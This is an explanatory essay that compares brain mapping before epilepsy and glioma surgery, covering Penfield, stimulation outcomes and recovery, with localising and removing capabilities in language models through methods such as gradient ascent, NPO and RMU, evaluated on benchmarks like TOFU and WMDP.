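# Mapping before removal: can locating a capability in a neural network prevent collateral loss when it is cut out?

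## The surgical sequence and its counterpart in a neural network

Unlearning means changing a trained neural network so that it loses chosen knowledge or a chosen capability. A capability is an ability to perform a kind of task, such as arithmetic or writing code, rather than knowledge of a single fact. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, list harmful biases, sensitive data and copyrighted or outdated text among the things that large language models pick up in training and that developers may later want to remove. Unlearning often causes collateral loss, which means the network also gets worse at things the developer meant to keep. One proposed remedy is localisation, which means identifying the parts of the network responsible for the unwanted material so that the developer can change only those parts.

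Brain surgeons have mapped the brain before removing tissue for about a century. The best-known procedure comes from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and the neurophysiologist Herbert Jasper, who treated patients with epilepsy in Montreal. Their procedure is a good source of questions about networks, but it is only an analogy. Lee and colleagues do not draw it, and it is not the name of an established unlearning method.

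### Penfield and Jasper in Montreal

Surgeons operated for epilepsy before they had a reliable map of the brain. Feindel writes in *Role of Brain Science in the Evolution of Epilepsy Surgery* that surgeons in the early nineteenth century assumed that cutting out the scar causing the seizures would cure the patient. They mostly failed, partly because they lacked antisepsis and anaesthesia and partly because they did not know what each area of the brain did. Fedor Krause in Germany later adopted electrical stimulation from animal experiments for use during surgery. Otfrid Foerster added local anaesthesia, so that patients stayed awake and could report what the current made them feel. Penfield spent six months with Foerster in 1928 and took the method to Montreal the same year.

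Penfield's first epilepsy patient there, R.M., had fallen from a horse ten years earlier and was having up to 20 seizures a day. *Development of Surgical Therapy of Epilepsy at the Montreal Neurological Institute* (Feindel, 1991) describes three operations. In the first, Penfield located the motor strip by stimulation and removed a small area of cortex near it, but the seizures continued. In the second, he opened the other side of the skull, found nothing abnormal and removed nothing. In the third, three years after the first, he removed a wide area of scarred temporal lobe, and the seizures became much rarer. Penfield could therefore find the movement area he had to protect from the start, but had more difficulty finding the source of the seizures.

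Jasper addressed that second problem by recording the brain's electrical activity, first through the scalp and then from the exposed cortex. In *History of the Early Development of Electroencephalography and Clinical Neurophysiology*, he recalled that Penfield doubted whether anyone could locate a seizure's source from the scalp, but eventually agreed to operate on a couple of Jasper's patients as a trial. Jasper began commuting to Montreal in 1937, and his laboratory at the Montreal Neurological Institute opened early in 1939. In its first year, the staff examined more than 500 patients with epilepsy and judged that about half had some form of generalised epilepsy, in which seizures have no single local source, so the surgeon has no place to cut even with an accurate map. Penfield and Jasper's joint book, *Epilepsy and the Functional Anatomy of the Human Brain* (1954), drew on operations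 on about 750 awake patients.

### Why each patient needed a map

An anatomical atlas shows where the areas for speech and movement usually lie. But when a tumour pushes the folds of the brain out of place, the surgeon cannot recognise the motor area by eye. *Cognitive and Emotional Mapping With SEEG* recounts that before Penfield, surgeons avoided most of the language-dominant hemisphere for fear of causing aphasia, a loss of the ability to use or understand words.

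The surgeon also could not infer the side of speech from the patient's handedness. Roberts (1952), in *Alterations in Speech Produced by Cerebral Stimulation and Excision*, a thesis on Penfield's cases, described seven left-handed patients in whom stimulating the usual speech areas on the left did not disturb speech, and who had no aphasia after surgery on that side. All seven had suffered a brain injury before the age of two. A few other left-handers in the series had speech sites on the left and became aphasic after their operations. Later work in Montreal helps explain the difference. Leblanc (2024), in *The Pavlovian interpretation of speech and aphasia*, reports that only 15% of left-handed people have speech mainly on the right, and that speech moves across only after severe damage to the left hemisphere in childhood.

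Penfield first tried cruder ways of locating speech in the brain. Leblanc describes him injecting a local anaesthetic into the classical speech areas, which left small cysts, and pressing on the cortex with the ball of his thumb. Neither method interrupted speech. By about 1946, Penfield had settled on electric current.

### Two uses of the electrode

Surgeons stimulate the brain for two purposes. They try to reproduce the patient's usual seizure, which helps to identify the tissue to remove, and they try to disturb speech, movement or another function, which identifies the tissue to spare. *Probabilistic mapping of language networks from high frequency activity* (Perrone‐Bertolotti, Alexandre and colleagues, 2020) traces both uses back to Penfield and Jasper.

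The 1951 operation on a patient called P.S. shows how surgeons searched for tissue to remove. His attacks began with coloured lights, after which he stopped responding and fumbled with his clothes. When the surgeon passed current through an electrode deep in the temporal lobe, near the amygdala, P.S. stared, stopped answering questions and began plucking at the anaesthetist's coat. Penfield's earlier temporal operations had mostly removed only the outer cortex, and had stopped or controlled seizures in a little over half of patients. Feindel reports that the success rate rose from 50% to 65% after results like this one led surgeons to remove the deeper structures as well.

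Surgeons identify tissue to spare by stimulation mapping. They apply current to points on the brain while the patient performs a task, to find which points the task depends on. Roberts describes how Penfield's team mapped speech. The surgeon touched the cortex with a pair of electrodes, usually at 60 pulses a second and 6 to 12 volts, and marked each point with a small paper ticket, while the patient counted aloud or named pictures. The team had shown the patient the pictures beforehand and discarded any he could not name at once, so they could attribute a later failure to the current. One patient, while counting, jumped from 6 to 20 and then back to 9. Another, looking at a picture of a foot, could say only that it was what you put in your shoes, but named it as soon as the electrodes were removed.

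A site is called positive if stimulating it disturbs the task, and negative otherwise. Roberts discarded a positive result if the patient had a seizure or its warning signs, if the difficulty outlasted the current, if stimulating the same point again had no effect, or if the recording showed an after-discharge, a burst of abnormal activity that continues once the current stops. These rules matter because current can set off activity far from the electrode, and the surgeon then attributes the disturbance to the wrong spot.

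Feindel's account of M.G., a 24-year-old operated on in 1953, shows both uses in one operation. M.G.'s seizures started in his right foot and calf. The surgeon could see a small tumour in the groove between the motor and sensory areas, but it had displaced the folds on either side, so he could not tell which was motor and which was sensory. Current at several points behind the tumour gave M.G. pins and needles from the hip down to the sole. Current at one point made his calf contract, which he likened to the start of his attacks. Other points made his fingers or face tingle, which had never been part of a seizure. The surgeon removed the tumour with a thin border of sensory cortex, then stimulated the motor area again. The leg, foot and toes still moved under current, although M.G. could not move his toes at will. He was left with a mild weakness that gradually improved, and apart from one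 attack two days after surgery, he had no seizures for 42 years.

Surgeons call tissue eloquent cortex if removing it causes a clear loss of speech, movement or sensation. Positive sites are the best available guide to eloquent cortex, but the two do not coincide. Penfield and Roberts found three zones in the left hemisphere where current disturbed speech, and Leblanc summarises the effects of surgery in each. Removing tissue from the supplementary motor area, on the upper and inner surface of the frontal lobe, left patients completely mute, but they recovered within about ten days. Cutting close to Broca's area, lower in the frontal lobe, caused an aphasia that improved more slowly. Removing tissue from the rear zone, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, caused permanent aphasia. The electrode interrupted speech in all three zones, so a positive site shows that a function currently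 uses the tissue, but not whether the function can do without it.

Among right-handed patients whose left speech areas the team had tested, Roberts counted 65 with some aphasia after surgery and 15 with none. The team had found positive sites in 54 of the 65 and in 10 of the 15, so finding speech sites did little to distinguish the patients who had aphasia from those who did not. The counts are only limited evidence against mapping, because surgeons looked for the sites in order to cut elsewhere, and the counts don't show how close the cuts came. They also include temporary disturbances. Still, a map did not guarantee surgery without loss, and modern figures support this.

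### The parts of a transformer

The networks discussed here are mostly transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the numbers in the lists, and after the last layer the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

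A layer has two main parts. Its attention heads move information between tokens: a head working on the word "she" may copy in information from a name earlier in the sentence. Its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each token separately. Lee and colleagues, following earlier work by Geva and colleagues, write the MLP's output for an input x as

M(x) = f(W_K x) W_V = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

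W_K and W_V are tables of numbers learned in training, and f is a simple non-linear function. Each term of the sum belongs to one neuron. The coefficient m measures how strongly that neuron responds to the input, and the value vector v is the fixed list of numbers the neuron adds to the output. On this reading, an MLP works like a memory, with the m's as the lookup and the v's as the stored content. LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the two models in Lee and colleagues' experiments, is small by current standards. It has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 MLP neurons, for a total of nearly 459,000 MLP neurons.

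Weights, such as the entries of W_K and W_V, are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. Activations, such as the m's, are numbers the network computes for each input. A layer's activations for one token form a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers often find that a direction in that space, meaning a particular pattern across many numbers, tracks something recognisable, such as the language of the text. Layers, heads, neurons, weights and directions are all components, meaning parts of a network that researchers can single out.

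The distinction between activations and weights matches the surgeon's two instruments fairly well. Altering an activation during one run disturbs the network for that run only, much as the electrode disturbs the brain temporarily. Changing the weights corresponds to excision, because the change persists in later runs.

### Unlearning without a map

Most unlearning methods skip the mapping step. The developer collects a forget set, examples of what the network should lose, and usually a retain set, examples of what it should keep. The developer then trains the network further on these examples, which may change weights anywhere in the network or only in layers the developer has picked.

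Gradient ascent is the simplest method. Ordinary training nudges every weight in the direction that makes the training text more probable. Gradient ascent nudges the weights the opposite way on the forget set, so the network becomes less and less likely to produce that text. The procedure has no built-in stopping point, and if it runs too long, the network's general language ability breaks down.

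In gradient difference, the developer lowers the forget set's probability at each step while also raising the retain set's, and a weight sets the balance between them. The network then keeps what the retain examples cover, but abilities that the retain set omits get no direct protection.

Preference-based methods adapt the way developers train chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses only the worse answers, and treats every answer in the forget set as one. Its loss for an answer is (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where r is the answer's probability under the changing network divided by its probability under the original, and β is a constant. The loss flattens out as r falls towards zero, so training changes the network less once it has become unlikely to give the answer. This makes NPO much less likely than gradient ascent to wreck the network.

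RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on a network's internal activations instead of its answers. The developer chooses a layer and draws a random direction. Training then pushes the layer's activations on forget-set text towards that direction, which scrambles the input to later layers. A second loss term keeps the layer's activations on retain-set text close to their original values. RMU changes only a few layers, but developers usually choose them by trial and error, without first finding where the unwanted knowledge lies.

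According to Lee and colleagues, current unlearning methods erase unrelated knowledge, a rephrased question can bring back the supposedly lost answer, and someone with access to the weights can often extract it. They also cite Hong and colleagues (2024), who found that existing methods mainly change how the network retrieves knowledge and leave the value vectors that store it mostly unchanged. Researchers developed localised unlearning in response to problems like these. They first score components by their relevance to the forget set, then train only the highest-scoring ones.

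### The two sequences side by side

| Step | Epilepsy surgery | Localised removal in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Say what should go | The patient's seizures | The forget set |
| Say what should stay | Speech, movement, sensation | The retain set and tests of other abilities |
| Map | Current at marked points while the patient counts or names pictures | Disturbing or scoring components while the network processes examples |
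| Check the map | Repeat the stimulation, discard doubtful points | Compare with equally many components chosen at random |
| Remove | Cut out the seizure tissue, stopping short of positive sites | Switch off the mapped components or retrain only those |
| Test again | Examine speech and movement, follow the patient for years | Rerun both sets of tests, try to bring the knowledge back |

The steps of the two procedures match more closely than their maps do. Surgeons avoid cutting at positive sites on the functional map. For example, they use a picture-naming test to find the sites a patient needs for speech so that they can spare them. In most network methods, researchers look for the components that the unwanted capability depends on and cut those.

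Surgeons also map their target, as the cases of P.S. and M.G. show. But that target is a source of seizures, often scarred or tumorous tissue that the patient can do without, and surgeons separately check what the surrounding tissue does. Unwanted knowledge in a network has no such damage to distinguish it. It comes from the same training as everything else the network learns, and the neurons that support it may have other functions too.

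Even a perfectly accurate map of what to remove can therefore fail to prevent collateral loss. Suppose switching off one neuron ruins a model's answers about a fictional author. This shows that those answers depend on the neuron, but not whether French grammar does too. To find out, the researcher would have to run the same test on French grammar and on every other ability worth keeping, as Penfield's team did for speech. The retain set in gradient difference or RMU is a partial substitute. Training with it penalises damage to the model's performance on the examples it contains, but does not show where in the network the underlying abilities lie.

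The two kinds of map also fail differently. If a surgeon's map of the functional sites to preserve misses one, the patient may lose a function, and if it marks too many, some seizure tissue stays in. If a map of the network components to remove misses one, the unwanted capability may survive, and if it marks one by mistake, removing that component may also remove something useful.

Engineers have one large advantage over Penfield, who could not put back what he had cut out. They can copy the weights, make the cut on the copy, test it, and discard it if the result is bad. A poor map therefore does less harm, provided their tests catch the damage. A language model has far more abilities to test than those a surgeon checks by asking an awake patient to count and name pictures.

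## How surgeons map before cutting, and how often function is still lost

Most recent evidence on surgical mapping comes from operations on gliomas, tumours that grow from the brain's supporting cells and spread into the surrounding tissue. Even in patients who speak normally, a glioma often occupies tissue used for speech, so cutting only inside the tumour can still cause aphasia. Glioma surgery is therefore a closer match for unlearning than the removal of an epileptic scar, because the target can occupy the same place as a function that must be preserved.

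### A mapping session

Surgeons at the University of California, San Francisco, mapped language in 250 consecutive glioma patients between 1997 and 2005. *Functional Outcome after Language Mapping for Glioma Resection* (Sanai, Mirzadeh and Berger, 2008) describes the procedure. A neuropsychologist first tests the patient's language to establish a baseline. The surgeon opens the skull over the tumour and up to 3 cm of surrounding brain while the patient is sedated. The anaesthetist then stops the sedatives so that the patient is awake for the mapping.

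The surgeon touches the cortex with two electrode tips 5 mm apart and passes a current of 60 pulses a second for three or four seconds. The current starts at 1.5 milliamps and goes no higher than 6. Numbered labels mark the stimulation points, about one per square centimetre of exposed cortex. During stimulation, the patient counts from 1 to 50, names line drawings or reads single words from a screen. The surgeon tests every point three times and treats it as positive if the patient fails twice, since anyone can miss a word by chance. If the patient stops counting but the mouth or throat also moves, the team does not record speech arrest, because the current may only have made the muscles contract.

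The team also watches for after-discharges, as Penfield's did, and these limit how strong the current can be. But if the current is too weak, a language site can look negative. *Language Mapping Using Stereo Electroencephalography* (Aron, Jonas and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends that, if stimulation has no effect, the surgeon raise the current up to the level at which after-discharges begin. The review covers depth electrodes, which surgeons implant before the main operation to allow more time for testing, but the same compromise applies on the operating table. If the current sets off a seizure, the surgeon can usually stop it by pouring ice-cold saline over the cortex.

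Once the map is complete, the surgeon cuts no closer than 1 cm to any positive site. Aron and colleagues describe this margin as the generally accepted distance for avoiding a serious permanent deficit. The map has one point per square centimetre, so the margin is about the distance between neighbouring points.

Surgeons keep mapping during the removal because beneath the cortex lies white matter, bundles of fibres that connect one brain area to another. *Involvement of White Matter Language Tracts in Glioma* (Aabedi, Young et al., 2022) describes how surgeons protect these bundles. Before the operation, they reconstruct the main ones from an MRI scan that tracks how water moves through the tissue. The scan alone is not enough, because the brain shifts once tissue is removed. As the cut approaches a bundle, the surgeon therefore stimulates the floor of the cavity while the patient performs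 a task. If the patient makes no errors in at least two of three trials, the surgeon removes another few millimetres and stimulates again.

Surgeons used to open the skull widely enough to find at least one positive site before they cut. That site served as a control, showing that the current was strong enough and the task sensitive enough to detect language in that patient. Sanai and colleagues made smaller openings and were willing to operate even if they found no positive site. Of the 3,281 points they stimulated, 187 (5.7%) were positive, and 42% of patients had no positive site. In those patients, the surgeon could not tell from the map whether the exposed cortex had no role in language or the test had failed to detect one.

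### How often patients lose function

One week after surgery, 56 of the 250 patients (22.4%) had new or worse language problems. The proportion fell to 9.6% at one month and 2.4% at three months. At six months, four of the 243 surviving patients (1.6%) still had a deficit. These figures measure change from each patient's own baseline, and more than a third of the patients had some language difficulty before the operation. The figures also cover only language. Two patients permanently lost part of their vision, and two had lasting weakness. Since every patient had mapping, the series cannot show how many would have lost language without it.

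*Impact of intraoperative stimulation brain mapping on glioma surgery outcome* (De Witt Hamer, Robles and colleagues, 2012) pooled 90 reports on 8,091 patients to compare surgery with and without mapping. Late severe deficits occurred in 3.4% of patients with mapping and 8.2% without. If mapping caused the whole difference, it would prevent one such deficit in about every 21 operations.

Mapping may not have caused the whole difference, because nobody assigned these patients to it at random. An awake patient has to stay calm and speak well enough for the team to notice an error. Sanai and colleagues did not map patients with aphasia, confusion or a severe language barrier, and left them out of the analysis. If other hospitals operated on such patients without mapping, the unmapped groups would have contained more people who were already doing badly. But surgeons are also most likely to use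 mapping when a tumour lies near speech or movement areas, where any operation is riskier, and this biases the comparison in the other direction.

*Contribution of intraoperative electrical stimulations in surgery of low grade gliomas* (Duffau, Lopes and colleagues, 2005) compared two periods in one department, which avoided differences between hospitals. From 1985 to 1996, surgeons operated on 100 patients with slow-growing gliomas without mapping, and 17% had severe permanent deficits. From 1996 to 2003, they operated on 122 patients with mapping, and 6.5% had such deficits. The case for mapping is stronger because the second group does not seem to have been easier to treat: 62% of the tumours lay in eloquent areas, up from 35%, and surgeons removed the whole visible tumour in 25.4% of patients, up from 6%. However, the mapped patients all came later, so other improvements in the department,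 such as better scans or more experienced surgeons, may explain part of the difference.

Pooling more studies of this kind gives a more precise estimate but does not remove a bias they share. *Impact of awake mapping on extent of resection*, a 2025 meta-analysis of slow-growing gliomas, estimates the risk of a late deficit after awake surgery at 0.27 times the risk under general anaesthesia (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.54). It shows no clear difference in deficits soon after surgery. *Glioma surgery with awake language mapping versus generalized anesthesia*, another meta-analysis, also associates awake mapping with fewer long-term language deficits. But Riaz, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy and safety of awake craniotomy versus general anesthesia for glioma resection*, concluded that neither approach was superior and called for good randomised trials. In epilepsy surgery, Aron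 and colleagues know of no proper comparison between operations with and without language mapping.

A randomised trial called SAFE should help by comparing awake surgery with surgery under general anaesthesia. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The SAFE-Trial* lists a target of 246 patients with suspected glioblastoma, the fastest-growing kind of glioma, in eloquent areas. Half have awake surgery, in which stimulation sets the limits of the removal. The other half have general anaesthesia, and according to the summary on Syfrah, the surgeon judges the safe limits. BiotechHunter's *The SAFE-Trial* lists completion dates of September 2026 for the main measurements and September 2027 for the whole study. No results appear to be public yet. The trial will test the awake operation as a whole, so it will not isolate the effect of the map. It also may not settle the question for slow-growing tumours, which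 leave the brain more time to adapt.

The reported rate of loss also depends heavily on when and how researchers look for it. *Beyond the cortex, early deficits, late recovery* (Nassor, Mousazadeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten non-randomised studies of awake glioma surgery with 532 patients. In one study, all seven patients had a deficit immediately after the operation. In another, four of 18 patients had a deficit when tested at one week.

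The review gives a range of 0 to 47% for deficits that lasted at least three months, but the low and high figures measure different things. Three of the studies looked for lasting language deficits in all the patients they followed up, and found them in none of 225, none of 81 and one of 18. The 47% comes from a fourth study, by Papagno and colleagues, which tested skills separately. In some of its patients, surgeons had removed part of the uncinate fasciculus, a fibre bundle linking the frontal and temporal lobes. Three months later, eight of 17 patients in that group scored below the normal range when asked to name famous faces, compared with two of 20 whose bundle was intact. The tumour's position determined which patients had part of the bundle removed, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, the contrast shows how a general language test could miss a loss that patients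 would notice whenever they met someone they knew. Nassor and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence on both early and lasting deficits as very low.

### Functions nobody tested and sites the current missed

A map shows only the functions that the patient was using during stimulation. Aron and colleagues report that simple tasks such as counting or reciting the alphabet miss about two thirds of the language sites that more specific tasks reveal. Yet the tasks vary widely between hospitals. Zhu, Korona and colleagues (2025), in *Electrical Cortical Stimulation for Language Mapping in Epilepsy Surgery*, reviewed 45 studies with 1,196 participants and found no task that all of the studies used. Only two studies asked patients to produce verbs, and none tested verbal fluency, for example by asking patients to name as many animals as possible. During surgery, the patient's stamina and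 the risk of infection limit how many tasks the team can use.

Even the right task can fail to reveal a language site. Sanai and colleagues found no frontal language site in 59 of the patients they mapped there. After surgery, 12 of the 59 had temporary language deficits and one had a permanent deficit. Of 129 patients with no temporal site, 12 had deficits, two of them permanent. The surgeons accept that their tests may have missed language sites near the tumour. Swelling or a damaged blood vessel could also explain some of these losses. Scans of 38 patients with deficits showed tissue starved of blood beside the cavity in five, which no functional map can prevent, though all five recovered their language.

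The hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, may be a more systematic blind spot for stimulation mapping. According to Aron and colleagues, stimulating it does not consistently disturb language, but several studies have found that patients name things less well after surgeons remove a healthy hippocampus. Aron and colleagues suggest that it belongs to a wider naming network but is not a critical hub, so local current does not disrupt naming.

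Aron and colleagues know of no report of a massive permanent language deficit after correct mapping of the main frontal and rear language areas. Patients with negative results there seem to be protected from such a deficit, although they say this still needs precise evaluation.

### Current that spreads, and sites the patient can do without

Current from a stimulating electrode can disturb tissue far from it. Penfield's team had to guard against this, and it is still a problem. Aron and colleagues cite recordings in which stimulating one point caused naming errors while also changing activity in distant parts of the brain.

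Borchers, Himmelbach and colleagues (2012), in *Direct electrical stimulation of human cortex*, use this problem to question whether stimulation deserves its reputation as the gold standard for mapping brain functions. They argue that current applied at the surface affects a large volume of tissue, and that its effects depend on nearby and distant anatomy in ways that are hard to predict. Stimulating the same site can either produce a response or suppress one. In their view, stimulation does not support firmer conclusions about what a brain area does than other methods do.

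A surgeon could reply that stimulation only has to predict which cuts will do harm, not explain how the brain works. The outcome studies give that reply some support, within the limits of their designs. But the critique still matters for any method that researchers validate against stimulation. Aabedi and colleagues cite a study of 64 patients in which fibre scans picked up 97% of the naming sites that stimulation had found. The 97% measures agreement with stimulation, so where stimulation misses a site or marks one wrongly, a scan that agrees with it is also wrong.

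Surgeons can also misread a positive result. Stimulating a negative motor area stops voluntary movement, including movement of the tongue, so the patient falls silent and the team may mistake the area for a language site. Zhu and colleagues warn about this mistake. To distinguish a negative motor area from a language area, the surgeon can ask the patient to move the tongue quickly from side to side during stimulation. Zhu and colleagues also note that hospitals disagree about slurred speech, which some count as a language error and others as a false positive.

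Removing a negative motor area can disrupt speech for months, even when the team has identified it correctly. Nassor and colleagues describe four patients who lost such an area because a tumour had invaded it. All four had trouble planning the movements of speech. They returned to work after an average of 5.5 months and came close to full recovery after an average of 8.7 months. Although the area was a false positive as a language site, the patients needed it to speak normally until they recovered.

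Other positive sites contribute to language, but removing them causes only a slight or temporary loss. Penfield called such sites dispensable. Aron and colleagues give the underside of the temporal lobe as an example. In one study, almost 60% of patients who lost positive sites there were noticeably worse at naming objects within a year, compared with 9% of those whose sites the surgeon had spared. By two years, the patients who had declined had at least partly recovered. A surgeon who spares every positive site will therefore leave behind some diseased tissue that could have been removed with only a temporary loss.

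### Damaged pathways

A patient can also lose language when the cortical sites survive but the white matter fibres connecting them are damaged. Aabedi and colleagues report that damage to white matter is more likely to be permanent than damage to cortex. Some fibre bundles matter more for language than others. Stimulation and injury both implicate the arcuate fasciculus, which runs between the frontal and temporal language areas, and the inferior fronto-occipital fasciculus, which runs from the frontal lobe to the back of the brain. Surgeons have partly cut another bundle, the inferior longitudinal fasciculus, without causing a language deficit.

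Findings on the removal of the uncinate fasciculus conflict. Papagno's group linked its removal to trouble with people's names, but Aabedi and colleagues cite a second study in which surgeons stimulated and removed parts of it without consequence. The results may differ because the two groups tested different things.

### Removing connected sites that stimulation had cleared

If the brain works as a network, a site's connections might reveal a risk that testing with an electrode does not. *The impact of high functional connectivity network hub resection* (Lee, Faltermeier and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea in 26 patients with gliomas on the left side of the brain. Before surgery, the researchers recorded each patient's brain activity at rest with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. They divided the brain into about 3,000 cubes,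 each 8 mm across, and measured how closely the activity in each cube followed activity elsewhere, relative to the opposite side of the brain. They classed the top third as highly connected.

The surgeons decided what to remove without using these measurements. Twenty-three of the patients had awake language mapping, in which 11 of 288 stimulated points were positive. The surgeons spared the positive sites, as usual, and removed tumour elsewhere, which also removed some highly connected tissue that stimulation had not marked as important. On average, patients lost 11.8% of the highly connected tissue on the tumour's side, and the most any patient lost was 50%.

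The researchers tested language the day before surgery and again about two days after. Patients read words aloud, repeated four-syllable words and named pictures. They also described who was doing what to whom in a drawing, which tests grammar, and answered spoken questions such as which fruit is used to make wine. Of the 20 patients who lost any highly connected tissue, 14 (70%) got worse on at least one task, compared with two of the six (33%) who lost none. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

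The results for separate tasks were more suggestive. All three patients who lost at least a quarter of their highly connected tissue got worse at answering the spoken questions, compared with six of the 20 tested who lost less (p = 0.04). Across the whole group, patients who lost more of this tissue tended to decline more on the spoken questions (the amount removed accounted for 24% of the variation) and on grammar (16%). The researchers found no such relation for reading, repetition or naming pictures.

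This fits the idea that the map missed functions because nobody tested them. During surgery, patients had named pictures, read words and completed short phrases, and the losses that correlated with connectivity appeared in two harder tasks. But the evidence is weak. The comparison at the 25% threshold depends on three patients, and the researchers chose that threshold because it was the midpoint of the range they had observed. Testing five tasks also makes it more likely that a p-value will fall just under 0.05 by chance. And a larger removal probably takes out more connected tissue and causes more swelling, so connectivity may not explain the losses.

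Eighteen patients returned for testing after an average of 2.2 months, and by then the relation had disappeared. Eleven patients had declined early on the spoken questions or grammar, and nine of them had returned to baseline. One of the nine, a 41-year-old man, had lost two of his four highly connected sites. Two days after surgery, his scores had fallen by 61% on grammar and 70% on the spoken questions, but both later recovered. Of the two patients who did not recover, one had a stroke that damaged the inferior fronto-occipital fasciculus and the other's tumour had grown back. The connectivity map may therefore help surgeons warn patients about the first weeks. The study provides no evidence that sparing these sites would prevent lasting loss, though eight patients did not return for later testing.

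### Recovery and reorganisation

Of the 56 patients in Sanai and colleagues' series who had new or worse language problems a week after surgery, 52 returned to their baseline or better. Some of this recovery comes from swelling going down, but there is also good evidence that other tissue takes over the lost function. Aabedi and colleagues report that when a glioma grows back and the patient has a second awake operation, surgeons find that some language sites have moved away from the original tumour. They also report that after removal of the supplementary motor area, which left Penfield's patients mute for a few days, more than 90% of patients in some series had recovered completely by six months.

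Researchers disagree about where a displaced function moves. Aabedi and colleagues cite a study of 73 patients in which MEG recordings, taken at diagnosis and again when the tumour had grown back, showed language activity shifting towards the opposite side of the brain. In 5.5% of patients it had switched sides completely. Two smaller studies, of 12 and 14 patients, found no increase in connections on the opposite side. How much each side takes over probably varies from patient to patient.

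Neuroscience News describes a study of direct brain recordings made after surgeons removed a hub in the speech network. The surgeons kept the electrodes in place or put them back in the same position. Responses to speech sounds changed rapidly in areas far from the operation, and the wider network then partly compensated.

Recovery makes it harder to judge a map by surgical outcomes. If a patient speaks normally six months after surgeons removed a positive site, the map may have been wrong, or it may have been right on the day of the operation and the brain has since reorganised. A neural network's weights do not reorganise after an ablation unless someone trains it further, so testing the network straight afterwards checks the map more directly than examining a patient months after surgery.

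Not every patient recovers, and the state of the brain before surgery may matter as much as the cut. *Longitudinal assessment of network reorganizations and language recovery in postoperative patients* describes 34 people who had awake surgery for gliomas on the left side. Twenty-eight regained at least 80% of their original language score within three months or 85% within six, and the connections in their language networks recovered over the same period. The other six recovered poorly, and their networks were severely disrupted before the operation and stayed that way. Aabedi and colleagues identify white matter as the likely limit on recovery, because cortex elsewhere can take over a task only if the fibres that would connect it are still there.

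## Choosing the tests for what is removed and what is spared

A general language test can miss the loss of a specific ability, such as naming famous faces, and tests of a network after unlearning can also miss specific losses. The examples the developer chooses determine what the network loses, but other losses will go unnoticed unless the tests cover them.

### Drawing the boundary

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, used invented knowledge to separate what is removed from what is spared as cleanly as they could. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, then trained models on all 4,000 pairs. Because the authors are invented, the models can only have learned about them from this training. An unlearning method must remove what a model learned about 2, 10 or 20 of them and keep the rest. The researchers can also train a reference model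 on everything except the pairs to be forgotten, to see how a model behaves if it never learned them. To measure collateral loss, they question the unlearned model about the remaining invented authors, then real authors, then general facts, moving progressively further from the removed material.

Real knowledge has no such boundary. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge that could help someone make biological, chemical or cyber weapons. According to *TULIP* (2026), the set now has 3,668 questions, more than half of them on cybersecurity. The questions leave out the most dangerous material and cover knowledge close to it, so the score is a proxy. The forget set contains passages from GitHub and biology papers, which also include plenty of ordinary biology. It leaves out the questions themselves because the aim is to remove a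 whole field of knowledge using a limited sample of it.

For the retain set, they first collected harmless text on biology and security. Their unlearning method worked better with general Wikipedia text, and they attributed this to the biology and security text teaching the network some of what they wanted to remove. Using Wikipedia text left the abilities closest to the target without direct protection.

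### Losses near the target

That method, a forerunner of RMU called CUT, lowered the accuracy of the model Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity ones, where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects, accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. When Li and colleagues looked at single subjects, college biology and college computer science held up, but virology and computer security fell sharply. The average easily hides such losses because, if every subject counts equally, a 25-point fall in one lowers it by less than half a point.

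MMLU is also multiple-choice, and a network that still picks the right letter may be unable to write a sensible answer. Ko, Just and colleagues therefore used open questions in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025). They took keywords from the forget set, had a language model write harmless questions about them, and discarded any that could be answered from the forget set. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 10. After RMU, the average grade on 105 such questions fell from 7.8 to 4.5, and 45.7% of the answers got the lowest grade, although the MMLU score dropped by only 1.1 points. For example, the network could not coherently explain how virology relates to other sciences.

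Ko and colleagues then trained a model to search for further questions that the unlearned network would fail. Of the 75 questions they kept for RMU, 98.7% got the lowest grade, while the original network had scored above that grade on all of them. This percentage does not estimate how often a user would encounter a failure, because the search model was rewarded for finding failures, but it does show that there are gaps MMLU cannot detect. To repair such gaps, Ko and colleagues tried adding the failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again, for three rounds, with a method based on gradient ascent. In every round a new search found new failures, with at least 87% of the questions getting the lowest grade.

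### What the common scores miss

Researchers still use WMDP and MMLU together, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026). A WMDP score near 25% means the network answers about as well as it would by guessing, but it could still hold the knowledge internally. Li and colleagues checked this by training linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the network's activations. The probes did only slightly better than guessing.

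TOFU has a subtler measure of forgetting, built on the truth ratio:

R = average probability of several wrong answers ÷ probability of a reworded right answer

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. R is low if the network still favours the truth. To get the score, called forget quality, researchers compare the values of R from the unlearned model with those from the reference model, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. Forget quality is the p-value, so a high value means the test could not tell the two models apart. That can also happen because there are too few questions, and removing two authors leaves only 40. The larger difficulty is the reference model. For a real language model, someone would have to repeat the original training without the forget set, and *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) leaves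 such measures out of its experiments as impractical.

TOFU's measure of retention, model utility, combines results on three sets of questions about things the model should keep. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) defines it as a harmonic mean of three kinds of score, which drops steeply if any one of them does. *TULIP* averages only one kind of score, the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one. Papers that report "model utility" on TOFU can therefore be measuring different things.

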